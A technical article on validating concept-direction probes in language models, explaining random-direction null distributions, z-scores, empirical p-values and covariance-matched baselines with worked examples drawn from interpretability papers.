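# Validating language-model probes with random-direction null distributions and standardised effect sizes

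## Concept directions and why their scores need a comparison

Interpretability research tries to work out what the numbers inside a neural network represent. In large language models, much of this work relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which *Representational Capacity* (2026) defines as the proposal that models represent concepts as linear directions in the space of their internal vectors. A researcher who adopts the hypothesis looks for a direction that corresponds to a concept, such as the truth of a statement, and then has to show that the two are related. The usual evidence is the distance between true and false statements along the direction, or a comparison of that distance with the distance along randomly chosen directions.

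### Activations, projections and notation

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of D numbers for each one. This vector is called the residual stream, and D is its width. Each layer takes the vector as input and adds its output to it, so the vector after layer 15 is the token's starting vector plus the outputs of the first fifteen layers.

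Here, an activation is the value of the residual stream at one layer and one token, both of which researchers must choose. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) swapped activations between prompts ending in true statements and prompts ending in false ones, and looked for the positions where the swap changed the model's preference for "TRUE" over "FALSE". For LLaMA-2-13B, they chose layer 15 at the punctuation mark that ends the statement.

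A direction is a vector w of length 1. The projection of an activation x on w is the dot product w · x, which is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. It reduces the D coordinates of x to one score.

Suppose two conditions, such as true and false statements, have average activations μ₊ and μ₋, and let Δ (Delta) be the difference μ₊ − μ₋. Because the dot product is linear, the gap between their average projections onto w is w · μ₊ − w · μ₋ = w · Δ. Since w has length 1, the gap also equals the length of Δ times the cosine of the angle between w and Δ. Activations also vary within each condition. The covariance matrix Σ (Sigma) describes this variation and is computed after subtracting from each activation the mean of its own condition.

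| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| D | width: number of coordinates in the residual stream |
| x | one activation |
| μ₊, μ₋ | average activation in each condition |
| Δ = μ₊ − μ₋ | mean difference |
| Σ | within-condition covariance, a D × D matrix |
| w | unit direction |
| w · x | projection of one activation |
| w · Δ | gap between the conditions along w |
| wᵀΣw | variance of projections within a condition |

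### Where a direction comes from

A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that predicts a property from activations, and its weights give a concept direction. The simplest method, difference of means, averages the activations in each condition, subtracts one average from the other to get Δ, and divides Δ by its length, giving w = Δ / ‖Δ‖. Marks and Tegmark call the resulting classifier a mass-mean probe.

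Logistic regression instead models the probability that x belongs to the first condition as σ(θ · x + b), where σ is the S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. An optimiser adjusts θ and b to make the known labels as probable as possible, and dividing θ by its length gives w. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) uses this distinction to class mass-mean probes and support vector machines (which look for the boundary with the widest margin) as geometric, and logistic regression as statistical.

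Logistic regression and the difference of means can give different directions even with unlimited data. Suppose that both conditions are Gaussian with the same covariance Σ, and let Δ be the difference between their means. The quadratic terms cancel in the log of the density ratio, leaving ΔᵀΣ⁻¹x plus a constant. Logistic regression therefore converges to the direction of Σ⁻¹Δ, as Marks and Tegmark also prove, whereas the difference of means converges to Δ. The factor Σ⁻¹ turns the probe away from directions in which the examples vary for unrelated reasons.

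In a two-dimensional example, let Δ = (2, 0), and let an unrelated feature such as topic vary along the diagonal, so that Σ has 5 in both diagonal entries and 4 in the others. Along Δ, the gap is 2 and the within-condition standard deviation is √5, or 2.24. Logistic regression would find the direction (0.78, −0.62), where the gap is 1.56 and the standard deviation is 1.05. This direction separates the conditions better despite its smaller gap, because the standard deviation shrinks by a larger factor. Marks and Tegmark nevertheless argue that Δ is the better guess at the feature's own direction, because the interfering feature causes the tilt in logistic regression. In their tests on larger models, the two kinds of probe classified about equally well but differed in how strongly they changed the model's output when added to its activations.

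### Training data and held-out data

A probe's score on its training examples is weak evidence. In a space of D dimensions, a flat boundary can separate up to D + 1 points in general position, however they are labelled. One of Marks and Tegmark's data sets has 354 statements, so if the activations had 1,024 dimensions, some linear probe would label every statement correctly even if the labels were random.

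Difference of means has the same weakness in a less obvious form. Suppose there are 100 examples per condition, no real difference between the conditions, and 1,024 coordinates that vary independently with standard deviation 1. Each coordinate of the estimated Δ has variance 1/100 + 1/100 = 0.02, so the expected squared length of Δ is 1,024 × 0.02 ≈ 20.5 and its length is about 4.5. Along w = Δ / ‖Δ‖, the training means of the two conditions are therefore about 4.5 apart, more than four times the standard deviation within either condition. This gap is entirely noise, and on new examples it would average zero.

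Researchers fit the direction on training data and score it on data held out from the fit. Marks and Tegmark trained on a random 80% of a data set and tested on the other 20%. They also ran a more demanding test on entirely different data sets. Probes trained on both "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" number comparisons classified statements about Spanish vocabulary with over 95% accuracy in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models.

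Held-out data of the same kind would have missed some confounds. The same paper includes probes trained to tell likely from unlikely text, with no reference to truth. These probes did well on the Spanish statements, where truth and probability correlate at 0.95, and worse than chance on some sets where the correlation is negative. If the Spanish set had been the only test, a probability direction could have been mistaken for a truth direction.

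### A raw gap has no scale

Suppose a probe trained on one set of statements gives a direction w in a model of width 1,024. On held-out statements from another set, Δ has length 8, the gap w · Δ is 2, and projections within each condition have a standard deviation of 2. Is a gap of 2 large?

We can't settle that from the number alone, because activations have no natural unit. In its final step, a language model takes the dot product of the last activation, λ, with a vector γ for each token in the vocabulary (the token's unembedding). These dot products determine the probabilities of the next token. If we multiply every λ by 10 and divide every γ by 10, the dot products and the model's output stay the same, but a gap of 2 in λ becomes 20. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) states more generally that any invertible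 linear transformation of one set of vectors leaves the probabilities unchanged if the matching inverse is applied to the other.

The other difficulty is that there are so many candidate directions. Every direction that is not exactly perpendicular to Δ has some gap, so a gap alone is not a finding. A space of D dimensions has only D mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones can grow exponentially with D. *Representational Capacity* describes the superposition hypothesis, which is that networks use these nearly perpendicular directions to represent more concepts than they have dimensions. A researcher can also try many of these directions until one scores well.

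### Random directions are nearly perpendicular

To see how close to perpendicular two arbitrary directions are, let u be a unit vector drawn so that every direction is equally likely, and let v be any fixed unit vector. Rotating the whole space does not change the distribution of u, so we can rotate it until v points along the first axis. The cosine between u and v is then u₁, the first coordinate of u.

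Since u and −u are equally likely, the average of u₁ is 0. Since u has length 1, the squares of its coordinates add up to 1:

u₁² + u₂² + … + u_D² = 1.

All D coordinates have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/D. The variance of the cosine is therefore 1/D and its standard deviation is 1/√D. At D = 1,024 the standard deviation is 1/32, or about 0.031, and a cosine one standard deviation above zero corresponds to an angle of 88.2 degrees. At D = 8,192 the standard deviation is about 0.011 and the corresponding angle is 89.4 degrees. Only one of the two vectors has to be random, so the result also holds for the angle between a random direction and a fixed Δ measured in a real model.

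Two arbitrary directions in a residual stream of width 1,024 are typically about 88 degrees apart. Intuition from two or three dimensions is misleading here, because two arrows drawn at that angle on paper would look deliberately arranged. Calling two concepts "orthogonal" is therefore informative only if the magnitude of their cosine is clearly smaller than 1/√D, the typical size for arbitrary pairs in D dimensions.

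### The dispute over concept geometry

A dispute over a prize-winning paper by Park and colleagues shows why the comparison matters. They studied the unembedding vectors of Gemma-2B, a small Google model of width 2,048, and of LLaMA-3-8B. They first whitened the vectors by centring them and rescaling the space so that the vocabulary varied equally in all directions. They then estimated a vector for each of several hundred categories in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges English words in a hierarchy. They reported that the vector for a category, such as *animal*, is perpendicular to the difference between that vector and the vector for a subcategory, such as *mammal*. They also reported that sibling categories, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, form the corners of a polytope, a solid with flat faces. They interpreted both patterns as the geometric form of semantic hierarchy.

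*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, ICLR 2025) reported the same patterns in random data. The researchers ran the original code and settings on new word lists. One grouped emotions under headings such as joy and sadness, and another had five nonsense categories, each containing about a hundred unrelated objects. Joy words spread around zero on the sadness axis, although one might expect opposites to score negatively there. The nonsense categories produced both the perpendicular plots and the polytopes. The researchers also replaced Gemma's unembedding matrix with a random, untrained one, and animal categories still formed polytopes.

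They attribute the results to the combination of whitening and high dimension. Suppose six tokens, a to f, have whitened vectors that are perpendicular and of length 1. A made-up category "blegg" contains a, b and c, and its subcategory "lant" contains only a. With the scaling that Park and colleagues prescribe, the blegg vector is the average (a + b + c)/3 and the lant vector is a. The product of blegg with lant is 1/3, and so is the product of blegg with itself, so blegg is exactly perpendicular to lant minus blegg even though the categories are meaningless. (The critique writes blegg as the plain sum, for which the relation fails.) Real vocabularies have more tokens than dimensions, which rules out exact perpendicularity, but the critics expect it to hold up to terms of order 1/√D. The polytope result requires even less, because a few points in a space of 2,048 dimensions almost never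 fall inside the solid that the others span.

Kiho Park replied in the comments under an earlier post by the critics, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*. He agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines and reported new ones. He pointed out that the joy plot was made without estimating a vector for joy. When he estimated one, its cosine with sadness was 0.22, about ten times the 0.022 typical of random pairs at that width. He also paired subcategories with random parent categories, and the perpendicularity disappeared, so high dimension alone does not produce the hierarchical pattern. The perpendicularity disappears because the difference "child minus parent" subtracts the parent, so it points away from the parent when the two are unrelated.

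Set inclusion, however, is enough to make the vectors perpendicular. Park shuffled the unembeddings among the tokens, so that "mammal" became an arbitrary list of words inside an equally arbitrary "animal" list, and the vectors stayed perpendicular, as in the blegg example. When he removed the overlap by estimating the vectors from split training data, they stayed perpendicular for the real vocabulary but not for the shuffled one. Park is defending his own paper here, and Golechha and colleagues still describe the results as "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces" in their conference abstract. But if his last control is sound, the geometry does reflect the hierarchy, though no one could have told this effect from an artefact using the original figures. A reader repeated the nonsense test with tokens drawn at random from Gemma's vocabulary and found something similar for the polytopes,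 which still appeared but had corners closer to the centre than those of the animal categories.

The dispute concerns whitened unembeddings. Probe scores on residual-stream activations raise somewhat different problems, but they also need a suitable comparison. In the illustration, where the direction has a gap of 2, the z-score against random directions tests whether the direction is unusual, meaning that few others in the same space would show so large a gap. Cohen's d is the standard measure of how well the direction separates the conditions, given the variation among true statements and among false ones.

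## The z-score against random directions

The random-direction z-score measures how far a concept direction's result lies from the results of random directions on the same activations. Calculating it requires a unit direction w, a set of labelled activations, and a statistic that turns any direction into a number. The simplest statistic is the gap between the two conditions along the direction.

### The procedure

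1. Compute the statistic for w and call the result t.
2. Draw D independent numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and divide the resulting vector by its length. This gives a random unit vector u.
3. Compute the same statistic for u, using the same activations.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are B random results.
5. Subtract the mean of the random results from t and divide by their standard deviation. This is z.
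6. Count the random results that are at least as large as t and call the count b. The rank of w is b + 1 out of B + 1, and its empirical p-value is (1 + b)/(1 + B).

Step 2 uses normally distributed coordinates because their joint density depends only on the length of the vector, so every direction is equally likely (isotropic), as *Accumulated Random Distances in High Dimensions* (2020) explains. Coordinates drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 would not work, because the vectors would point towards the corners of a cube more often than towards its faces.

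Computing the cosines between the random directions and w is a quick check on the code, because their standard deviation should be close to 1/√D. Luo, Liang and Xuan (*SteerCheck*, 2026) drew 320 isotropic directions for Qwen3-14B, which has width 5,120, and found a standard deviation of 0.0141, compared with an expected 1/√5,120 ≈ 0.0140. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) makes the same check in the much larger space of a model's trained parameters. The reciprocal of the variance of a random direction's scores there was about 10¹⁰, which matches the number of parameters.

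### The null distribution of the gap

For the gap, the null distribution follows from algebra, and the random draws only confirm it. A random direction's gap is ‖Δ‖ times its cosine with Δ. Since that cosine has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√D, the random gaps have mean 0 and standard deviation ‖Δ‖/√D. Dividing the gap of w by this standard deviation gives

z = (w · Δ) / (‖Δ‖/√D) = √D × cos(w, Δ).

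The length of Δ cancels, so z, unlike the raw gap, does not depend on the arbitrary unit of the activations.

If a model has width 1,024, Δ has length 2.5 and the cosine between w and Δ is 0.8, the gap is 2.5 × 0.8 = 2.0. Random directions have gaps with a standard deviation of 2.5/32 = 0.078, so z = 2.0/0.078 = 25.6, which is also 32 × 0.8. The gap in the earlier illustration was also 2, but Δ had length 8 and the cosine was 0.25, so z would be only 8. It is lower because a smaller share of Δ's squared length lies along w. This share equals the squared cosine, which is 64% in the new example and about 6% in the earlier one, where most of the difference between the conditions lay in other directions.

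The formula also implies that a direction can beat random directions while being nearly orthogonal to the mean difference. At a width of 1,024, a z of 3 requires a cosine of only 0.094, an angle of about 85 degrees. A direction with that cosine accounts for less than 1% of the squared length of the mean difference.

The shape of the null distribution is also known. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) gives the exact density of the angle θ between two random unit vectors in D dimensions, which is proportional to (sin θ)^(D−2). Even in five dimensions, the rescaled density is very close to normal. The approximation fails far from the centre, because a cosine cannot exceed 1 and so z cannot exceed √D. For z = 25.6 at width 1,024, the normal approximation gives a tail probability of about 10⁻¹⁴⁴, and the exact density gives about 10⁻²²⁹. Neither probability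 is worth reporting, because it was never plausible that the researcher chose w at random.

### When the direction comes from the same data

Suppose a researcher computes Δ from a data set, defines w as Δ/‖Δ‖, and compares w with random directions on the same data. The cosine between w and Δ is then 1, so z equals √D whatever the data contain. For a model of width D = 1,024, z is 32, and for D = 8,192 it is 90.5.

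Pure noise gives the same result. In the earlier example with 100 examples per condition and no real difference, the training gap was about 4.5. The gaps along random directions have a standard deviation of 4.5/32 = 0.14, so z is 32. When a published z is close to the square root of the model's width, readers should therefore ask which data the direction came from.

The identity doesn't hold exactly for other probes, but z is still a poor guide on their training data because it ranks directions by how closely they align with the mean difference, Δ. No direction can have a larger z than Δ. In the two-dimensional example of the previous section, logistic regression gave a direction that separated the conditions better than Δ did, but its cosine with Δ was 0.78, so its z would be lower.

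Held-out data remove the identity, because the direction w comes from a training mean difference and the gap from a separate test mean difference. If both differences contain only noise, they are unrelated, so their cosine behaves like that of two random vectors and z is a draw from a distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) makes held-out scoring its first rule for comparing models.

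If there is a real difference, held-out z measures how well the two estimates of it agree, which depends on the number of examples. Suppose the real difference has length r and the noise in each estimate has expected squared length s². The noise in the two estimates is independent, so on average only the real difference contributes to their dot product, and their cosine is roughly r²/(r² + s²). In the noise example above, s² is 20.5 with 100 examples per condition, so if r = 2, the cosine is about 0.16 and z is about 5. With 1,000 examples per condition, s² falls to 2.05 and z rises to about 21. With 10,000, z is about 30. The model is the same in all three cases, so a z-score should be reported with the sizes of the training and test sets.

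### Signed, absolute and squared gaps

The value of z also depends on how the researcher writes the statistic. Suppose that only the size of the gap matters, and the researcher uses |w · Δ|. The random gaps then fold over at zero and follow a half-normal distribution. Its mean is √(2/π), or 0.80, times the standard deviation of the signed gaps, and its own standard deviation is √(1 − 2/π), or 0.60, times that value. Squaring the gap gives yet another null. In the illustrative example, the three versions give these results:

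| Statistic | Value for w | Null mean | Null standard deviation | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 2.0 | 0 | 0.078 | 25.6 |
| Absolute gap | 2.0 | 0.062 | 0.047 | 41.1 |
| Squared gap | 4.0 | 0.0061 | 0.0086 | 463 |

Every row uses the same direction and activations. Z-scores from two papers are comparable only if both papers used the same statistic. Ranks are less sensitive to the choice of statistic. For example, the absolute and squared gaps always give w the same rank, because squaring preserves the order of absolute values.

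Whether to use the sign depends on how the direction was found. A difference of means has a sign, so a gap of the opposite sign on held-out data counts against it. A principal component (the direction along which a set of points varies most) has no natural sign. If the researcher flips it to make the result positive, the random directions must be flipped in the same way, which taking absolute values does. Otherwise w gets the better of two signs while each random direction gets only one, and the p-value is about half what it should be.

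Absolute values need some care when the effect is small, because the absolute values for random directions average above zero. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) measures how strongly the internal states from which language models predict the next token lie along a direction for the unigram prior, which is how common each token is regardless of context. It compares the absolute value of the average loading with the values for 200 random unit vectors. The loading was well above the random values in models from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, but close to them at 405 billion. The 405-billion-parameter loading could therefore be visibly positive on a plot and still be no larger than chance alignment.

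In other cases, the main result depends on the sign of the z-score. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) studies models that match images to captions. It isolates the residual, the part of a caption's vector that an operator such as "not" contributes, and measures how well this residual picks out images that satisfy the caption. For each concept, it compares the residual with 1,000 random unit vectors perpendicular to the concept's vector, whose scores average 0.50. The residual for "not A" scored 0.65 (z = 1.2). The residual for "neither A nor B" scored 0.18 (z = −3.3), so it ranked the images largely in reverse, and reporting only the absolute value of z would have made it look successful.

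The paper also reports percentiles, which do not match the z-scores. If the null distribution were normal, z-scores of 1.2 and −3.3 would fall at about the 88th and 0.05th percentiles, but the paper gives the 80th and 0.5th. Either the random results are not normally distributed or averaging over many concepts distorts the figures. In both cases the percentile is safer, because it makes no assumption about the shape of the null distribution.

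### Non-linear statistics

The gap is linear in the direction u, so reversing u reverses the gap's sign, and the null distribution is centred on zero. Most other statistics don't have such a simple null distribution, so the researcher has to estimate it from the random draws or derive a new formula.

*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) derives a random-direction null distribution for a quadratic statistic, g(u) = D × uᵀGu / tr(G), where G is a matrix built from gradients and tr(G) is the sum of its diagonal entries. Since the squared coordinates of u average 1/D, g averages 1 over random directions. Its variance is about 2 divided by the effective number of directions in G. If G contains only one direction, such as Δ, then g is the square of the ordinary z-score and has variance 2.

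Some of the probes in that paper consist of several directions, and the noise in their average score shrinks inversely with the square root of the number of directions. A probe for 16 parts of speech has 15 directions, so its null distribution is just over a quarter as wide as that of a one-direction probe on the same matrix. Drawing more random probes estimates the null distribution more precisely but does not narrow it.

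AUROC, the probability that a random example of one condition scores above a random example of the other, is also non-linear. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tests probes that distinguish evaluation prompts from ordinary use in six models. As a control, it draws random directions with 10 seeds at every layer and scores them on 100 test prompts of each kind. Their AUROCs stay near 0.5, which the paper contrasts with the 0.7 or more reached by trained probes. Random directions are guaranteed to average 0.5, because reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.8 into 0.2 and both versions are equally likely to be drawn. The evidence is therefore the spread of the random scores, which the paper describes as tight. Some spread is unavoidable, since with 100 prompts of each kind, sampling error alone gives an AUROC a standard deviation of about 0.04.

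The average score of random directions is no longer fixed if the researcher ignores the sign and picks the best layer. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examines studies of the same concept that report the largest |AUROC − 0.5| over all layers, in models with 24 to 36 layers. If the AUROCs of random directions had a standard deviation of 0.05 at each of 30 independent layers, the best layer would typically be 0.11 away from 0.5 by chance. The baseline for such a score is therefore the score of an uninformative direction after the same search over layers.

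Noël ran controls of this kind and found that a direction with no information about evaluation still reproduced a substantial part of each published score. The search over layers explains some of this. The data set that these studies use also contributes, because its evaluation items are synthetic multiple-choice questions and its other items are real user requests, so many directions separate the two groups by their form.

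### How many random directions to draw

Using more random directions, B, gives a more precise estimate of the null distribution. If the results are roughly normal, the estimated standard deviation has a relative error of about 1/√(2(B − 1)), which is 24% with 10 directions, 7% with 100 and 2% with 1,000.

In the illustrative example, where the exact z is 25.6, a researcher who draws 10 random directions would get a z between about 18 and 47 in 95% of attempts. With 1,000 directions, the range narrows to between 24.5 and 26.8. Drawing more directions makes z more precise but should not make it keep growing. If z does keep growing with the number of directions, B, that suggests a mistake. Most likely, the researcher has divided by the standard error of the random mean, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√B, instead of by the standard deviation.

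A z-score based on very few random directions can be extremely large. Radwan (2026), in *Nine Emotion Centroids*, built a direction for valence (how pleasant or unpleasant something is) and removed it from the activations of three language models. In Qwen3-8B, this lowered sentiment classification accuracy by 37.2 percentage points. Removing random directions lowered it by 0.08 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.19, and Radwan reports a z of 196. But that standard deviation was estimated from only three random directions. Even if the random results are normally distributed, a 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half the estimate to more than six times it, which gives a z between about 31 and 376. The effect is clearly larger than those of the random directions, but the estimate of 196 is very imprecise.

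The calculation can also fail outright. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, removed concept directions from 29 models and compared each with 10 random directions. In 8 of the 472 model-concept pairs, the random results showed no measurable variation, so the denominator was zero and z was infinite.

### Empirical p-values

The p-value in step 6 does not use the standard deviation. Suppose w is no different from a random direction. Then w and the B random directions are B + 1 draws from the same distribution, and w is equally likely to take any rank among them. The chance that at most b random directions do at least as well as w is therefore (1 + b)/(1 + B).

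Many programs compute b/B instead, which can give a p-value of zero. Phipson and Smyth (2010) show in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* that this is wrong, because w beats all B random directions with probability 1/(1 + B) even when there is no effect. With B = 1,000, a result that occurs by chance once in 1,001 attempts would be reported as p = 0. Counting w among the draws corrects this and makes the smallest possible p-value 1/(1 + B).

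The error hardly matters for a single test, but it matters more as the number of tests grows. Phipson and Smyth give the example of 30,000 genes with 1,000 random draws each. About 30 genes would get a p-value of exactly zero even if none had any effect, and no correction for multiple testing could remove them, since zero times any number is still zero. A study that scans 40 layers for 25 concepts makes 1,000 tests, so with 1,000 draws per test it would get about one such zero by chance.

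B also determines the smallest p-value a test can give, which is 1/(B + 1). *Gumbel based p-value approximations for spatial scan statistics*, a paper on detecting geographical clusters, recommends values such as 19, 99 or 999, for which a 5% threshold falls exactly on a possible p-value. With 19 random directions, w has to beat all of them to reach 0.05. Luo and colleagues found that their first choice of 100 was too low. They compared one direction with three families of random directions and corrected for multiple tests by multiplying the smallest p-value by three. The lowest corrected value they could have obtained was 3/101, or 0.030, which is above their threshold of 0.01. They raised B to 320, which lowers the minimum to 0.0093.

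Results near the threshold need more draws than clear-cut ones. According to *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions*, a paper on protein structure, estimating a p-value near α with a standard error of ε takes about α(1 − α)/ε² draws. For a p-value near 0.05 and a standard error of 0.005, that is about 1,900 draws.

With 10 random directions, Henry could not get a p-value below 1/11, or 0.09, for any single combination of model and concept. Henry therefore relies on the pattern across combinations. The concept direction beat all 10 random directions in all 472 combinations counted. This count excludes 21 combinations in which removing the concept direction did not reduce the separation. Including them as failures would lower the success rate to 96%, still far above the 9% expected by chance.

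Henry prefers this count to the ratio of the concept direction's effect to the random directions' effects. The random effects are close to 1/D, where D is the model's width, so the ratio doubles when the width doubles, "for arithmetic reasons alone". The z-score of the gap has a milder version of this problem. It contains √D, so it is not directly comparable between models of different width.

Once w beats every random direction, p stays at its floor however large the effect is, whereas z keeps increasing with the effect. With 1,000 random directions, a z of 5 and a z of 25.6 would almost always both give p = 0.001. Reporting the rank with z, B and the null's standard deviation shows readers how unusual the direction is and how precise the figure is.

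### A held-out example: valence in images

Radwan also tested whether a valence direction exists in CLIP, a model that represents images as vectors, here with 768 coordinates. Radwan used about 50 images for each of nine emotion categories, such as a contented dog for tenderness and decomposing fruit for disgust. The direction was the first principal component of the nine category averages. This step used no pleasantness ratings, although the images were already sorted by emotion.

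The test used held-out images from EmoSet, a large collection with valence ratings from crowdworkers. Radwan projected each image onto the direction and computed the correlation between the projections and the ratings. The correlation was 0.636 over 11,811 images, compared with 0.81 for a model trained on the ratings. Radwan then drew 1,000 random directions, and none had a correlation above 0.112 in absolute value. With b = 0 and B = 1,000, the empirical p-value is 1/1,001, or about 0.001. Absolute values are appropriate here because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary.

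Radwan gives the limit of the random correlations but not their standard deviation, so z can only be estimated. The largest of 1,000 absolute values from a normal distribution is typically about 3.4 standard deviations. If the limit of 0.112 is that largest value, the standard deviation is about 0.033 and z is about 19.

The paper also reports a conventional p-value below 10⁻⁵⁰ for the correlation. This tests whether the correlation could be zero in the wider population of images, which is a much easier test to pass. With 11,811 images, even a random direction's correlation of 0.112 would have a conventional p-value below 10⁻³⁰, so only the comparison with other directions shows that the valence direction is unusual.

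The study's abstract gives 11,811 as the number of test images, but a table gives the same number for the supervised model's training labels, so the size of the held-out set is uncertain. The paper also calls its comparison a "permutation null", although it draws new directions and leaves the ratings in place. A true permutation test would shuffle the ratings and refit the direction each time, so its null would account for the fitting, unlike one built from random directions. Isotropic draws also ignore that activations vary much more along some directions than others, which can make the null too narrow.

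## Random directions that match the spread of real activations

Most of the variance in activations lies along a few directions, which is called anisotropy. An isotropic random direction mixes all D directions in similar proportions, so activations usually vary little along it. A direction estimated from data leans towards the high-variance directions even when it is unrelated to the concept, and this alone can make it score higher than the random directions.

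### How unequal the variance is

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained logistic regression probes for truth on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 25, they measured the share of activation variance along each probe's direction and along the most variable direction perpendicular to it. For arithmetic statements such as "37 + 15 = 52", the perpendicular direction accounted for 28 to 36% of the variance and the probe's direction for about 1% or less. If the variance were spread equally across the model's 4,096 dimensions, each direction would account for about 0.024%.

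For simple statements about cities, the truth direction accounted for 14 to 29% of the total variance, measured around the average of all training statements. These figures are high partly because total variance, unlike within-condition variance, includes the gap between the true and false means. With equal numbers of true and false statements, the total variance along w is wᵀΣw + (w · Δ)²/4, where the second term comes from the gap. If the gap is four within-condition standard deviations, for example, it accounts for 80% of the total variance along w.

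The effective dimension summarises the concentration in one number:

D_eff = (tr Σ)² / tr(Σ²),

where tr is again the sum of the diagonal entries. If k directions share the variance equally and the others have none, D_eff is k. If a single direction holds a share p, D_eff cannot exceed 1/p². The total covariance of the arithmetic statements therefore has an effective dimension of at most 8 to 13, depending on the task, in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

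Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, measured the same quantity, calling it the participation ratio. In three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, it was between 42 and 97 at the last token of a request's text, but only 9 to 15 at the control token that ends the prompt. These estimates come from 240 texts per model, and small samples make estimates of D_eff too low. For roughly normal data, estimating from n examples adds about 1/n to 1/D_eff, so with 240 texts a measured value of 40 would correspond to a true value of about 48.

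### Why noise can beat isotropic directions

For pure noise, the held-out isotropic z-score has a standard deviation of 1 only if the variance is equal in every direction. To see what happens otherwise, let a and b be the mean differences in the training and test data, respectively, and suppose both are pure noise. Their covariances are c₁Σ and c₂Σ, where c₁ and c₂ depend only on the numbers of examples.

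1. The expected squared lengths of a and b are c₁ tr(Σ) and c₂ tr(Σ).
2. Their dot product averages zero and has variance c₁c₂ tr(Σ²).
3. Dividing this variance by the product of the squared lengths gives the approximate variance of their cosine, tr(Σ²)/(tr Σ)², which is 1/D_eff.

The cosine therefore has a standard deviation of about 1/√D_eff. The isotropic z is √D times the cosine, so its standard deviation is about √(D/D_eff).

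For example, if D = 4,096 and D_eff = 40, the cosine between two noise estimates has a standard deviation of 0.16, whereas the isotropic formula gives 0.016, so z has a standard deviation of about 10. Roughly 38% of comparisons between noise estimates would then give a z above 3, and another 38% would give a z below −3. More data would not help, because c₁ and c₂ cancel. More random directions would not help either, because they only make the estimate of the wrong null distribution more precise.

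The approximation is less accurate when D_eff is very small, because step 3 uses average lengths and the actual lengths then vary a lot. If one direction holds 36% of the variance and the other 4,095 share the rest equally, D_eff is 7.7 and the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.36 for the cosine, but the exact value is about 0.26. The distribution is also far from normal in such cases, so simulating it is safer.

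Concentrated variance also explains a comparison in *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (Zhao, 2025). Zhao scored 636 sentences on a scale from despair to compassion and used ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights, to find a direction that predicts the scores. In five models, this direction accounted for between 1.6 and 4.8% of the total variance, more than any of 500 random directions. The average for the random directions ranged from 0.049% in the widest model (2,048 coordinates) to 0.259% in the narrowest (384), which is 1/D in both cases.

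A mean difference computed from meaningless labels would also do well on this test. The expected variance along a noise direction with covariance proportional to Σ is about tr(Σ²)/tr(Σ), or 1/D_eff of the total variance. With an effective dimension of 40, that is 2.5%, in the middle of Zhao's range. This calculation is only a guide, because ridge regression does not behave exactly like a mean difference. In Zhao's other control, which is more informative, directions fitted to shuffled scores accounted for substantially less variance than the real direction.

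The isotropic baseline is still in use. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) compares directions for the same concept in text and in images, and counts a cosine as above the baseline if it exceeds 2/√D, or about 0.03. This threshold can be too low when activations vary more in some directions than in others, because subtracting one activation from another does not remove the unequal variance. If the effective dimension were 40, the equivalent threshold would be 0.32. In one of the paper's models, the activations of two random pieces of text have an average cosine of 0.75, but this does not by itself undermine the threshold, because it largely reflects a mean that all activations share and that subtraction removes.

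### Sampling from the activation covariance

A better null distribution keeps some properties of the data fixed and randomises the rest, and the choice of which to keep can change the conclusion. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) measures how much the six leading directions of word displacements overlap between model families. The overlap is 0.698, compared with 0.025 when the words are shuffled. But the null rises to 0.636 when each word's displacement keeps its size and only its direction is randomised, so the directions account for only about 0.06 of the overlap.

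For concept directions, the most direct approach is to keep the covariance fixed:

1. Collect activations from the layer and token under study, and subtract from each the mean of its own condition.
2. Draw an independent standard normal number for each activation, multiply the activation by it, and add up the results.
3. Divide the sum by its length.

The sum in step 2 has covariance proportional to Σ, so the resulting directions are weighted towards the high-variance parts of the space as much as noise in a mean difference is.

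The null distribution of the gap again follows from algebra. Let s be the share of within-condition variance that lies along Δ, or ΔᵀΣΔ/(‖Δ‖² tr Σ). The gaps along the random directions average zero and have a standard deviation of about ‖Δ‖√s, so

z ≈ cos(w, Δ)/√s.

When s equals 1/D, the average share, this is the isotropic formula. The illustrative example with width 1,024, a Δ of length 2.5 and a gap of 2.0 gives very different z-scores depending on s:

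| Share of variance along Δ | Null standard deviation | z |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.056 | 35.8 |
| 0.098% (1/D) | 0.078 | 25.6 |
| 1% | 0.25 | 8.0 |
| 10% | 0.79 | 2.5 |

The first row shows that a covariance-matched null is not always stricter than an isotropic one. If the mean difference lies along directions where activations vary less than average, the matched random directions tend to align with it less than isotropic ones do, so they are easier for a probe to beat.

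The null can also be too strict, especially if the researcher uses the total covariance by mistake. Poulis and colleagues found that true and false statements that join two facts about cities form clearly separate clusters, and that the truth direction accounts for 29% of the total variance. If Δ pointed along that direction, z could not exceed 1/√0.29, or about 1.9, however well the direction separated the conditions. Subtracting each condition's mean removes the gap between conditions from the covariance, but this does not help if the concept is also a main source of variation within the conditions.

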